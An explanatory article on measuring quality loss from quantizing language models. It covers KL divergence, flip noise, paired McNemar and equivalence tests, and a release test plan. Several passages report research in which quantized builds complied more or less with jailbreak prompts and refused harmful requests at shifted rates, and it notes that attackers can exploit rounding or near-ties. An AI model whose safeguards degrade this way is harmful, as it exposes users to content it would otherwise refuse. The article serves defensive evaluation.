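Q4_K_M's most likely next token differs from the unquantized model's at about one position in 12, and even Q8_0's differs at one in 43. These measures distinguish builds whose benchmark averages are nearly the same.

Perplexity and KL divergence still depend on the test text. localbench's *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark* puts its samples in the model's own chat format, which is closer to real use than Wikipedia articles are. However, it computes KL divergence on the prompt, not on the model's output. Small differences can compound over a long answer, and a per-token average on fixed text doesn't measure that.

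Unsloth, which publishes GGUF builds of many popular models, has added a test called Divergence-300 @32. The original model and each build continue 300 prompts for 32 tokens, always choosing the most likely token, and Unsloth checks how closely the continuations match. The prompts come from coding-agent and mathematics benchmarks, long documents and non-Latin text.

Requiring all 32 tokens of a continuation to match is much stricter than requiring one token to match. If each token had an independent 8.1% chance of differing, as Q4_K_M's figure suggests, only 7% of continuations would match throughout. At Q8_0's rate, 47% would. More should match in practice, because real changes cluster where the top tokens are nearly tied. The test also counts harmless changes of wording as mismatches, and it stops long before the end of a typical reasoning answer.

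Unsloth has a commercial interest in the results. It uses them to promote its builds of Qwen3.8-27B as more than 10% better on top-token agreement than those of "every other provider" at the same size. Unsloth calls this measure "accuracy", but it measures agreement with the original model, whether or not the original is right. Unsloth also chose the test prompts. It kept them out of its calibration data, but it tuned that data for coding agents and chat, which is much the same kind of work as the test. It publishes its calibration file for others to check, and it admits that the new method improved its larger builds much less. An independent comparison on other prompts would be more convincing.

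Some makers of quantized builds acknowledge the limits of both metrics. *Comparing sub 50GB Llama 4 Scout quants (KLD/Top P)* opens with the warning that "KLD is not everything, PPL is even less so".

Comparing the weights directly takes less compute because it requires no test text. *TopoQuant* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) measures changes in the geometric structure of the attention weights. The measured distance stays stable at moderate compression and rises sharply below 4 bits, so it would do little to flag problems in the 4- to 8-bit builds that developers normally approve.

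### What a small distance can rule out

A low KL is good evidence that quantization has preserved benchmark scores. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) perturbed six models by increasing amounts and found that all of them kept their original accuracy while KL stayed below 0.01. Above that, accuracy fell sooner in mathematics and coding than in retrieval. Q8_0 and Q6_K would meet this cutoff, Q5_K_M would narrowly miss it, and Q4_K_M would have three times the allowed KL, even though its benchmark scores are usually close to the original's. KL values vary with the model and the text, so the comparison is rough, but the cutoff looks cautious.

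Pinsker's inequality also guarantees that, if the original's first choice leads the second by a probability margin of m, the build will have the same first choice as long as KL at that token is below m²/2. A lead of 0.5 is therefore safe below 0.125 nats, but a lead of 0.02 is safe only below 0.0002. The guarantee is weak for averages because it applies to single tokens. A mean of 0.031 nats, as for Q4_K_M, would still allow a quarter of tokens to lose a lead of 0.5, though far fewer do in practice.

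A small distance from the original model is least reassuring when it comes to refusal. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* measured how much each build's loss rose on the original model's replies to harmless prompts, which is closely related to KL divergence. The last column gives the change in Qwen's harmful replies when the start of the reply was forced, and the change in Llama's compliance with jailbreaks.

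| Model and build | Rise in loss (nats per token) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, AWQ | 0.080 | +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, default 4-bit | 0.144 | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MXFP4 | 0.265 | −0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, half-size error | 0.005 | −5.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | 0.032 | +1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, default 4-bit | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MXFP4 | 0.069 | −16.0 |

A developer choosing a Qwen build by loss would have picked AWQ and rejected MXFP4, the only one of the three with no significant shift in harmful replies. With Llama, a developer using the same rule would have picked a good build from the three real ones.

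The half-size error is the hardest case for any distance measure. A loss increase of 0.005 nats would raise a perplexity of 7.32 to about 7.36, which most testers would call near-lossless, yet the model's compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 points. No real quantizer produces this build, but it shows that behaviour can change even when the loss barely does.

KL divergence tracks compliance poorly partly because, for small errors, it grows roughly with the square of the error, while Llama's compliance changed almost in proportion to the error. Halving the error removed 87% of the rise in loss but only 44% of the drop in compliance. KL divergence also doesn't show whether compliance rose or fell. Reversing the rounding errors reduced likelihood by about as much or somewhat more, but moved compliance in the opposite direction.

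Kaya measured loss on harmless replies, so KL divergence on the first few tokens of replies to jailbreak prompts might have given more warning. A developer would still have to check which tokens gained probability to learn whether the build refused more or less often.

KL divergence is therefore most useful for rejecting damaged builds and for choosing between builds of one model before running more demanding tests, but it can't show that the chosen build is sound. Qamar and colleagues likewise say their own measures do not establish correctness, confidence calibration or safety, and Kadadekar found that text-similarity scores could stay stable while refusal rates fell sharply.

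## How can a real loss be told from noise?

Quantization has really lowered accuracy if more answers flip from right to wrong than from wrong to right, by a margin larger than chance would explain. The number of flips alone isn't enough to show a real loss, because answers also flip when the weights are unchanged. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, raise this objection to Dutta and colleagues' use of flips as a warning sign. They ran an unquantized Llama-3.1-8B on 25,282 questions, then reran it in different software, on one GPU instead of eight, and on an older type of GPU. In theory, none of these changes should affect an answer, but each flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of the results.

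They also object to treating a drop of up to 2 points as negligible. On a test that large, a drop of under 1 point can be strong evidence of damage if the tester compares the original and quantized models question by question.

### Why the same weights can give different answers

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The two small numbers add up to 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1 to them gives 1.0078. Starting with 1 gives a total of 1, because each small number is less than half the gap and is lost to rounding when added separately.

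A GPU splits a long sum into parts, and how it splits the sum depends on the size of the job. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, whose size varies with traffic. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that a GPU can therefore add the numbers for the same request in a different order on different runs. Changing the type or number of GPUs can also change the order.

As with quantization, these differences change the model's choice of next word only when the top candidates are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, but in another run "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The effect builds up over long answers. Across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 points on AIME 2024 and 1 point on the much larger MATH-500.

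The disturbance depends on the setup and does not vary randomly between runs. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found that running the same text alone repeatedly gave the same result every time. Batching changed over half of one model's margins when the texts were 256 tokens long, but none at 512 tokens. Someone who tested only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that batching had no effect.

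Some setups have no noise between repeated runs. In *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, Patodiya (2026) repeated runs on a laptop that handled one request at a time and got identical output every time.

### How many flips are noise?

Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, measured the noise on a server. Restarting a 4-billion-parameter model changed the wording of 24.6% of its answers and flipped 1.4% of the 3,380 graded results. Sending the same requests in a different order flipped 1.7%, and quantizing the weights to FP8 flipped 3.4%. Rane then switched on batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Restarts and reordering no longer changed any wording, but FP8 still flipped 3.4% of the results. The model ran only about 4% slower in this mode, and any remaining flip could be attributed to quantization.

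Without such kernels, a tester has to estimate the noise from several runs of the original model. Any two of Rane's three restarts differed on between 25 and 62 questions. Using only the pair with the fewest differences as a baseline made an unchanged model look faulty.

Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested two models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, that choose from a fixed list of options. Restarts and changes of software, batch size or calculation routine flipped at most 0.92% of 2,400 decisions. Q4_K_M flipped 5.8% of the smaller model's decisions and 3.5% of the larger model's, well above the noise. Q8_0 flipped 0.9% and 1.0%. These flips also came from quantization, because restarts in llama.cpp, where they ran the Q8_0 builds, flipped nothing. The noisiest restart, which flipped about as many decisions as Q8_0, was in different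 software.

Kübler and colleagues' results also show that noise explains only some of the flips. On MMLU-Pro, quantizing the weights to 4 bits flipped 10.3% of the 8-billion-parameter Llama's results, while rerunning the original model or changing its GPUs flipped at most 1.5%. The noise was greater on long answers, and 328 of the 331 flips in the plain rerun were on mathematics problems. On those problems, the 4-bit build flipped 18.9% of results and the plain rerun flipped 6.6%.

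The objection therefore holds for capability, since a flip doesn't show that a model got worse. But flips well above the noise are still evidence of a change, which matters to a developer who needs the build to behave like the original. Kaya's 8-bit builds served as a similar baseline in the refusal experiment.

### Testing losses against gains

Suppose the original gets 500 of 1,000 questions right and the build gets 480. The tester sorts the questions into a table.

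| | Build right | Build wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 440 | 60 losses (b) |
| Original wrong | 40 gains (c) | 460 |

The 900 questions on which the models agree give no information about which model is better. If quantization had not changed accuracy, each of the 100 flips would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. The test asks how often 100 fair coins would give at least 60 heads:

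p = Σ C(b+c, k) / 2^(b+c), for k from b to b+c

C(b+c, k) is the number of ways to choose k flips out of b+c. Here p is about 0.03, so a result this lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. This is the exact one-sided McNemar test, named after Quinn McNemar, who published the original version in 1947.

With 25 losses and 5 gains, accuracy would have fallen by the same 2 points, but p would be about 0.0002. The same drop is much stronger evidence of a real loss when fewer answers flip, because 30 coin tosses rarely split 25 to 5.

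Treating the two scores as independent discards this information. For two separate samples of questions, the standard error of the difference is √(2a(1 − a)/N), where a is accuracy and N the number of questions. With half the answers right, that comes to 2.2 points, and a 2-point drop looks like noise (p of about 0.19). But both models answered the same questions, and most of the luck in choosing those questions affects both scores equally. If accuracy has not changed, the correct standard error is

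√(flip rate / N)

or 1.0 point with 10% flips. The independent formula overstates the uncertainty by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, which is also the figure in Kübler and colleagues' example.

The test works for any yes-or-no result, such as whether a model refused a request. If a change in either direction would matter, the tester should double the smaller one-sided p-value.

Treating repeated runs of the same question as independent can exaggerate the evidence for a loss. With 3 losses and 1 gain, p is 0.31. Ten identical runs would give 30 losses and 10 gains, and counting each result separately would give p = 0.001, even though the repeats added no new information. Kübler and colleagues recommend averaging each question's results first, then using a permutation test on the averages.

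### How many questions are enough?

A test also needs a good chance of detecting a loss that matters. Testers usually aim for 80% power, which means that a real loss of the stated size would produce a significant result 80% of the time. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, Kübler and colleagues' power formula gives

N = 6.2 × flip rate / drop²

The factor of 6.2 is (1.645 + 0.842)², where 1.645 standard errors is the 5% cutoff and 0.842 is the extra distance needed for 80% power. Detecting a 1-point drop with 10% flips takes about 6,200 questions. Detecting a larger change, which might be a 5-point shift in refusals with 15% flips, takes about 370.

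The formula also gives the smallest loss that an existing test can reliably detect. For HumanEval's 164 coding problems, that loss is about 6 percentage points if 10% of answers flip. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) recommends calculating this figure before comparing 4-bit models, which would keep testers from reading much into a small test that found no loss. Questions on which the models never disagree make a test longer without increasing its power.

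### Results for real builds

The table shows some of Kübler and colleagues' results, combined across benchmarks. A negative drop is a gain. In the cache rows, the weights stay at 16 bits.

| Model | Part quantized | Drop in points | Flips | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none (rerun) | −0.02 | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | weights and activations, FP8 | −0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | weights, 4-bit | 1.73 | 12.6% | under 0.00001 |
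| Llama-3.1-8B | cache, FP8 | 0.79 | 9.0% | 0.00002 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | weights, 4-bit | 0.87 | 10.6% | 0.00001 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | weights and activations, 8-bit integers | 0.61 | 4.2% | 0.00001 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | cache, FP8 | 0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 |

The FP8 build of the smaller Llama had many flips, with 1,095 losses and 1,106 gains, and showed no sign of a drop in accuracy. The 8-bit integer build of the 70-billion-parameter Llama flipped less than half as often, but its 485 losses clearly outnumbered its 362 gains. A cutoff based only on the flip rate would have rejected the FP8 build and accepted the 8-bit integer build.

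The Mistral result shows that an average drop of under 1 point from 4-bit weights can be real. The same build fell by 5.5 points on IFEval, a much larger loss than the average shows. Kübler and colleagues therefore add two tests to the one in the table, one based on the benchmark with the clearest drop and one that combines the benchmarks' p-values.

They say in their abstract that the method can confidently detect drops of 0.3%. That figure comes from quantizing the larger Llama's cache, not its weights. The evidence is also weaker than the abstract suggests, because they count a loss as significant if any of their three tests gives a p-value below 5%, which allows a false-alarm rate of up to 15%. To hold the rate at 5%, they would need at least one p-value below 1.7%, and the smallest for this drop was 2.5%.

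A small p-value also doesn't show what caused the loss. The 4-bit build of the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost 39 points, but Kübler and colleagues suspect a bug in vLLM, the software they used, because the drop was much smaller in a spot check with other software. To attribute a loss to quantization, a tester has to run both models in the same software with the same settings.

### "No significant difference" does not mean equal

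Suppose a build has 6 losses and 2 gains on 100 questions. The p-value is 0.14, so the 4-point drop isn't significant, but the test was too small to tell whether the build is really worse. The 90% interval for the drop runs from about −0.6 to 8.6 points, which includes drops that most developers would reject.

To show that a build is good enough, the tester must first choose an equivalence margin, the largest acceptable difference from the original. If the margin is 2 points, the build is equivalent when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −2 and +2. This is the same as passing two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a loss of 2 points or more and one to rule out a gain that large. A developer who cares only about losses can ignore the limit on gains, which makes this a non-inferiority test.

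With 50 losses and 50 gains on 1,000 questions, the interval for the change in accuracy is about ±1.6 points. This shows equivalence within a margin of 2 points but not within 1, even though the measured difference is zero. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises setting the margin before seeing the data and basing it on a practical requirement instead of a round number.

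Patodiya compared coding models on 542 tasks, using a margin of 3 points. The Q4_K_M build of the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.7 points below the Q8_0 build, with an interval from −1.1 to 2.6. That interval lies within the margin, so the two were equivalent. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, Q4_K_M scored 3.3 points below the 16-bit original, with an interval from 0.9 to 5.7. The drop wasn't significant after correction for testing four model sizes, but the interval extends well past the margin, so the result doesn't establish non-inferiority either. Patodiya chose the margin after seeing the data, and the verdicts hold only for margins from 2.6 to 3.1 points, so the evidence of equivalence is weaker than if the margin had been fixed in advance.

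Published claims of near-lossless quantization rarely meet this standard. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that none had a margin set in advance. Singh also collected 309 comparisons from published results for quantized Llama 3.1 models. About 17% showed equivalence within 2 points, 6% showed a significant difference, and 78% showed neither. Many of those comparisons used few questions, so these percentages reflect the small size of the tests more than the quality of the models.

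The earlier sample-size formula also applies to non-inferiority, with the margin in place of the drop, assuming the true difference is zero. Singh uses the same factor of 6.2 for equivalence, but showing with 80% power that a build is neither better nor worse by more than the margin takes a factor of about 8.6. Singh found a typical flip rate of 14% on MMLU, so showing equivalence within 2 points there takes about 3,000 questions, not the 2,164 that Singh gives. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of questions.

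Refusal tests usually include far too few prompts to show that a loss is within a strict margin. If quantization changes whether the model refuses on 15% of harmful prompts, it would take about 9,300 such prompts to show that the refusal rate has fallen by less than 1 percentage point. A typical audit uses a few hundred, which is enough to detect a badly damaged model but not to rule out a small loss.

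### Testing many behaviours at once

A developer who tests 20 unchanged behaviours at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value must fall below 0.25%.

Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and detects more. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first failure. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2, the cutoffs are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two results are significant, and testing stops at the third. Only the first would be significant under Bonferroni's method. Patodiya used Holm's method across the four model sizes, which raised the smallest model's p-value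 from 0.036 to 0.142.

Kübler and colleagues found that an 8-bit weight-only build of the smaller Llama had 17 losses and 4 gains on GPQA, for a p-value of 0.004. But they tested ten builds with quantized weights on five or six benchmarks each, for a total of 57 combinations. Multiplying the p-value by 57 to account for this gives about 0.2, so chance could easily explain the result.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real losses harder to detect. With 20 behaviours and Bonferroni's cutoff, detecting a 5-point shift takes about 800 prompts instead of 370. When missing a loss would be dangerous, it may be better to treat an uncorrected result as tentative and retest it on new prompts, as Kaya did with the refusal tests.

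A developer who approves a build only when every behaviour passes its own non-inferiority test does not need to correct for multiple tests. A build with an unacceptable loss in one behaviour would pass that behaviour's test at most 5% of the time, so it would be approved no more often than that. But good builds often fail this rule. With 80% power on each of 20 independent tests, an unchanged build would pass all of them only about 1% of the time. Raising the power of each test to 99% increases that figure to 82%, but requires about two and a half times as many questions.

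### Losses the test can't find

Even a very large paired test can miss harm when losses and gains balance. On 31,275 questions, quantizing Blagojevich and Sunderland's 27-billion-parameter model to Q4_K_M turned 436 right answers wrong and 430 wrong answers right. The one-sided p-value is about 0.43, so there is no evidence of lower accuracy, but the test doesn't measure whether the losses fell mainly on one group of users.

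No statistical method can detect a change in a behaviour that the test doesn't measure. A million more questions like MMLU's would make the accuracy estimate extremely precise, but they wouldn't show whether quantization had changed the model's refusals.

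## What evaluation would reveal the losses that mean accuracy misses?

An evaluation can catch these losses by comparing the original and quantized models prompt by prompt, on each behaviour the developer relies on, under the conditions users will meet. Suppose a company has tested a 16-bit chat model for quality and safety and now wants to serve a 4-bit build of it to the public in English, French and Bengali. It could first reject badly damaged builds by their KL divergence from the original, which takes little compute to measure, but a build that passes this check still needs a full test.

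### The file and software that users will get

The company needs to test the exact file it plans to release, with the software and settings of the live service. Results for a related model or another build are a poor substitute. *K2-Horizon* gives scores for each official build in a family of models, and the loss from Q4_K_M ranged from zero at 32 billion parameters to 6.9 points at 3.7 billion. Attackers can also exploit rounding, so a clean result for the original model doesn't show that a quantized file from an unknown source is safe.

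Software faults can do more damage than rounding. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a guide to getting reliable tool calls from Kimi K2, advises using only copies of the model with an updated chat template, the text that marks where each message begins and ends. A tester using the older template might blame quantization for the failed tool calls.

Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, found that other companies' services often got different scores from its own when they ran the same open model. Its report *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of these cases to wrong sampling settings. The company now publishes a set of tests that checks the settings first. The set includes AIME 2025, a mathematics competition on which models write long answers, because short benchmarks can hide damage from quantization. Running the full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.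 None of its six parts tests refusal, so a company that cares about safety would have to add a refusal test.

### Measuring the noise

The company runs the original model twice, then an 8-bit build and the 4-bit build, all on the same prompts. The second run and the 8-bit build are the baseline for noise. These invented results compare each response to 2,650 harmful requests with the response from the original's first run.

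| Version | Stopped refusing | Started refusing | Net fall in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, second run | 60 | 58 | 0.1 points |
| 8-bit build | 110 | 104 | 0.2 points |
| 4-bit build | 270 | 130 | 5.3 points |

The 8-bit build changed over 200 results, but the changes nearly cancelled out. The 4-bit build changed more results, and those changes clearly leaned toward fewer refusals, so it does refuse less often.

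The 8-bit build also helps find the cause of a loss. If it had lost five points too, the company would suspect the chat template or the software, since rounding to 8 bits rarely does that much harm. The company should block the release for either fault, since both would harm users, but the repairs would differ.

### The same prompts, and limits set in advance

Every version of the model must receive identical prompts, including any hidden instructions, and have the same limit on answer length. In *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, changing the prompt layout moved a model's MMLU score by 2 to 10 points, while the largest change from 4-bit quantization on any of four benchmarks was 3.2 points. Each layout was tested on only 50 questions, so a 10-point range is five answers and much of it may be chance, but keeping the layout fixed takes no extra work.

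The company also has to decide how large a loss it would accept before it sees any results. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* proposes a five-line plan that states:

- which questions make up the sample;
- the significance level and the power;
- the highest flip rate the tester expects;
- the smallest loss the test could then detect;
- a promise to keep every question's result and to revise the plan if more results flip than expected.

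If the company expects 10% of results to flip but 14% do, a test designed to detect a 3-point loss can reliably detect only losses of about 3.5 points or more. The researchers could not check this in their own pilot study because they had not kept the results for each question.

### What to test

The table gives an example of a full plan. The build fails if the 90% interval for any change reaches the limit in the last column.

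| Behaviour | Prompts | Measure | Items | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | Mathematics, science and coding problems, of which the original solves 40 to 80% | Share solved | 1,800 | Fall of 3 points |
| Long tasks | Documents of the greatest length in use, and jobs that need tools | Share solved, with failed tool calls and tokens also recorded | 650 | Fall of 5 points |
| Harmful requests | Plain requests and jailbreaks | Share refused | 2,650 | Fall of 3 points |
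| Harmless requests that look harmful | Plain requests, and some in the style of a jailbreak | Share refused | 650 | Rise of 5 points |
| Confidence | Questions with known answers, at the threshold in use | Error rate among answers given; share answered | 2,000 | Error rate of 10%, or a fall of 5 points in the share answered |
| Truthfulness | Questions about well-known and obscure facts, with written answers | Share right, wrong and declined | 1,800 | Rise of 3 points in wrong answers |
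| Social bias | Ambiguous questions and open-ended writing about four groups | Share of biased responses, compared in pairs | 650 per group | Rise of 5 points for any group |
| Languages | Tasks and harmful requests in French and Bengali | Share solved; share refused | 950 of each per language | Fall of 5 points in either |

The limits are invented, and a medical service would want tighter ones. The numbers of items are based on the assumption that 15% of results flip for harmful requests and for the two other languages, and 10% elsewhere. The number in the confidence row is also based on the assumption that the original model answers 70% of the questions and gets 7% of those wrong. With these numbers, an unchanged build has about a 99% chance of passing each of the 15 tests, and about an 86% chance of passing them all if they are independent.

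Each row covers a failure that real builds have had. The hard tasks must be ones the original model can solve, because a model that is already guessing can hardly score lower. Long tasks need a separate row because averaging them with short ones can make a severe loss on long inputs look small. An agent can recover from failed tool calls and keep its score, so the company also counts those calls.

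A safety evaluation needs both harmful and harmless requests, because neither set alone can distinguish a model that is more cautious from one that is better at recognizing harm. The model also has to write its own replies, since a model whose refusals have been removed can still pick the safe option from a list.

The confidence row would catch a build like the 4-bit Gemma-3-4B, which lost little accuracy but stopped answering most of its questions. The truthfulness row counts admissions of ignorance separately from made-up answers, to show how a build responds when it has lost some facts. The bias row includes both set questions and free writing because a model can reliably choose the neutral option and still produce stereotypes in a story. For Bengali, the company needs native speakers to check the translations, or it may mistake a badly worded prompt for a loss of ability.

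### Losses and gains within groups

A net change within the limit can hide a serious loss in one part of the test. Suppose the 4-bit build had stopped refusing 150 of the 2,650 harmful requests and started refusing 140 others. It would pass, with a net fall of only 0.4 points. But if 300 of the requests were about self-harm, the build might have stopped refusing 35 of those and started refusing only 10. Refusal on that topic would then have fallen by 8.3 points. A split of 35 to 10 is too lopsided to attribute to chance, even if the company had checked 20 topics.

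The company should therefore publish both counts for each topic, language and social group, and say in advance which groups' losses can block a release. If it finds a loss in a group it did not name, it can retest that group on new prompts.

### Repeated samples and human labels

A chat service usually picks its words partly at random, so the company needs to test at the temperature used in deployment and sample each prompt several times. Suppose the original model always refuses a request and the quantized model refuses it 90% of the time. A single sample would reveal the change only 10% of the time, compared with 65% for ten samples. The company then averages the results for each prompt before it tests for a loss.

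Three samples per prompt would bring the plan to about 190,000 answers across the four runs. If that is too many, cutting samples is usually better than cutting prompts. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found that sampling five prompts ten times each detected changes to a model better than sampling one prompt 50 times.

With so many answers, a language model has to do most of the grading. Its mistakes do limited harm if they are equally common for both models, but they can distort the comparison if they are more common for one. Suppose 10% of the original's replies and 12% of the build's are harmful. If the grader catches 95% of the original's harmful replies but only 75% of the build's, perhaps because the build's replies ramble before getting to the point, the measured rates are 9.5% and 9.0%, and the build looks slightly safer than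 the original.

To catch this, at least two people should label several hundred replies without knowing which model wrote them. The sample should include many pairs where the grader found no difference, as well as pairs where it did, to avoid an imprecise human estimate like the one in Kaya's refusal tests.

### Choosing prompts near the decision boundary

A tester can shorten the evaluation by focusing on prompts where the original model gives its top two outputs nearly equal probability, since quantization is most likely to change those outputs. For multiple-choice questions, this means keeping the ones with the smallest margins between the top two answers.

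A written answer or a refusal has no single margin, so the tester can instead sample the original model ten times on each prompt and keep the prompts with mixed results. This would keep about 89% of the requests that the model refuses 80% of the time, but only about 10% of those it refuses 99% of the time. Each model probably needs its own list of prompts. Chauvin and colleagues tested very short inputs and found that a near-tie for one model was hardly more likely than any other input to be a near-tie for a different model.

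Kübler and colleagues shortened a version of MMLU-Pro in which the model writes out its answers. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on it ten times at a temperature of 0.3, then removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong.

| | All questions | Selected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 12,032 | 6,807 |
| Flips with 4-bit weights | 2,472 (20.5%) | 2,116 (31.1%) |
| Flips with an FP8 cache | 1,864 (15.5%) | 1,662 (24.4%) |

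The shorter test has 43% fewer questions but keeps 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by the cache. (Removing 5,604 questions, as reported, would have left 6,428, so one of the counts is wrong.) The ten extra runs required about 120,000 answers, and each later test saves fewer than 6,000, so the method saves work only for someone who tests more than 20 builds. Selecting multiple-choice questions by margin takes much less work because it needs only one run of the original, which the tester has to do anyway.

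One objection is that such a test exaggerates the effect of quantization. It does raise the percentages. If a build has 60 losses and 40 gains on 1,000 questions, accuracy falls by 2 points. If the tester removes 500 questions that never flip, the same build falls by 4 points. But the evidence for a loss is the same, because it depends on the split of 60 to 40, which hasn't changed. The tester can also recover the effect on the full test:

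overall change = s × change on selected items + (1 − s) × change on the rest

Here, s is the selected questions' share of the full test. If s is one half, a 4-point drop on the selected questions with no change on the rest lowers the overall score by 2 points.

The change on the remaining questions isn't always zero, since 356 of the 4-bit build's flips were on questions that Kübler and colleagues had removed. A faulty build might also fail on questions that the original model answers with complete confidence. The tester should therefore include a random sample of the remaining questions and report the two results separately. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) similarly gives flips near the decision boundary their own category when testing neural classifiers. In one of its tests, 8-bit rounding moved the boundary without changing any labels in the test set.

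Careless selection of test questions can make a model appear to have lost accuracy when it hasn't. If the tester kept only the near-ties that the original model happened to get right, even that same model would do worse on them when run again. The baseline therefore has to come from runs that weren't used for selection.

Even a well-made selection doesn't show how often ordinary users will notice a change, because near-ties may be much rarer in their requests than in the test. The test better indicates what an attacker could achieve by searching for near-ties.

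### Stating the precision

Papers need to report the precision at which a model ran. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tested whether models use hindsight when forecasting past events. The models received US economic data for a month and predicted the direction of the market. Jia calculated how much higher the share of pessimistic predictions was for crisis months than for calm months, then measured how much this gap grew when the prompt gave the date instead of hiding it. For Qwen3.6-27B, the result depended on the precision.

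| Precision | Effect of giving the date, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 (the reference) | 19.3 | 10.8 to 28.5 |
| 4-bit AWQ | 17.2 | 6.6 to 28.0 |
| BF16 | 5.6 | −2.3 to 13.4 |

Someone who tested the model at FP8 or 4 bits would conclude that the date triggers hindsight, while someone who tested it at BF16 would find no clear effect. The 4-bit version was also closer to the FP8 version than the BF16 version was, so the precision closest to the one in use isn't always the best guide.

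The difference between FP8 and BF16 may still be due to chance. Their intervals overlap, and treating the two results as independent gives a p-value of about 0.02, which would not be significant after correcting for the six comparisons Jia made (three measures at two precisions). The other two measures were stable at every precision. Jia calls the result boundary evidence and recommends that, whatever the cause, testers fix and report the precision. They also need to report how they parse answers, since accepting answers with a stray comma changed another model's result by 5.8 points.

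A useful statement names the exact file, the quantization method, the number of bits for weights, activations and cache, the software version, and the sampling settings. With these details, someone else can repeat the test or see why their own results differ.

### Models released in 4-bit form

Some recent models have no 16-bit original to compare with. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI did the later stages of training with over 90% of the weights in MXFP4. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar process for part of the model. Moonshot AI trained the 2.8-trillion-parameter *Kimi K3* with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward, according to its model card. When a Hugging Face user asked for a 16-bit version, others replied that there isn't one.

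Converting such a 4-bit file to 16 bits would only store the same rounded values in more space. DeepSeek's software keeps 32-bit copies of the weights during training, but they would make a poor reference because the model learned to work with the rounded ones. The released 4-bit model is the original in these cases, so its developer has to set absolute standards, such as refusing at least 95% of a set of harmful requests, and run the safety tests on the 4-bit weights.

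A paired comparison becomes useful again when someone other than the developer changes the released weights. NVIDIA (2026) released a build of Kimi K3 in NVFP4, a different 4-bit format, which a tester would compare with Moonshot's own 4-bit release. Few testers have the hardware to run both versions of such a large model. They can instead use Moonshot's paid service as the reference, as Moonshot does when it tests other companies, but any difference might then come from the software rather than the weights.

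### Closed services

Customers of a closed service often don't know the precision of its model and can't run the original themselves, so they have to trust what the company tells them. For example, Willison (2025) quotes Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, as saying that a cheaper version of the o3 model was not quantized and that the company would give a changed model a new name.

Worse answers are weak evidence that a model has been quantized. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports complaints that Anthropic had secretly scaled back its Claude models to save money or computing power. Anthropic replied that it had changed the default amount of reasoning in its coding tool, but denied doing so because of a shortage of computing power.

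Statistical tests of a service's output can detect some substitutions of a quantized model for the original. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tried three methods on 8-bit and 4-bit versions of three models, but none could reliably detect the 8-bit versions of Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

Near-ties make it cheap to monitor a service for changes. Chauvin and colleagues sent very short inputs to 131 commercial services, three times each at temperature zero. For 78% of the services, at least one input got more than one answer. If the answers to such an input later stop varying, something has probably changed. They monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight, one of which matched a public notice that the provider had replaced Mistral-7B with a different model. Hourly checks would cost about 50 cents a year per service.

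Chauvin and colleagues tested this method's accuracy on models altered by fine-tuning, deleted weights and random noise, but not on quantized ones. The method can't detect quantization that happened before the first check, and it doesn't show whether a change did any harm. A customer who depends on a closed service could use it to detect changes, then rerun a saved set of test prompts whenever it finds one.

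### A cheaper version

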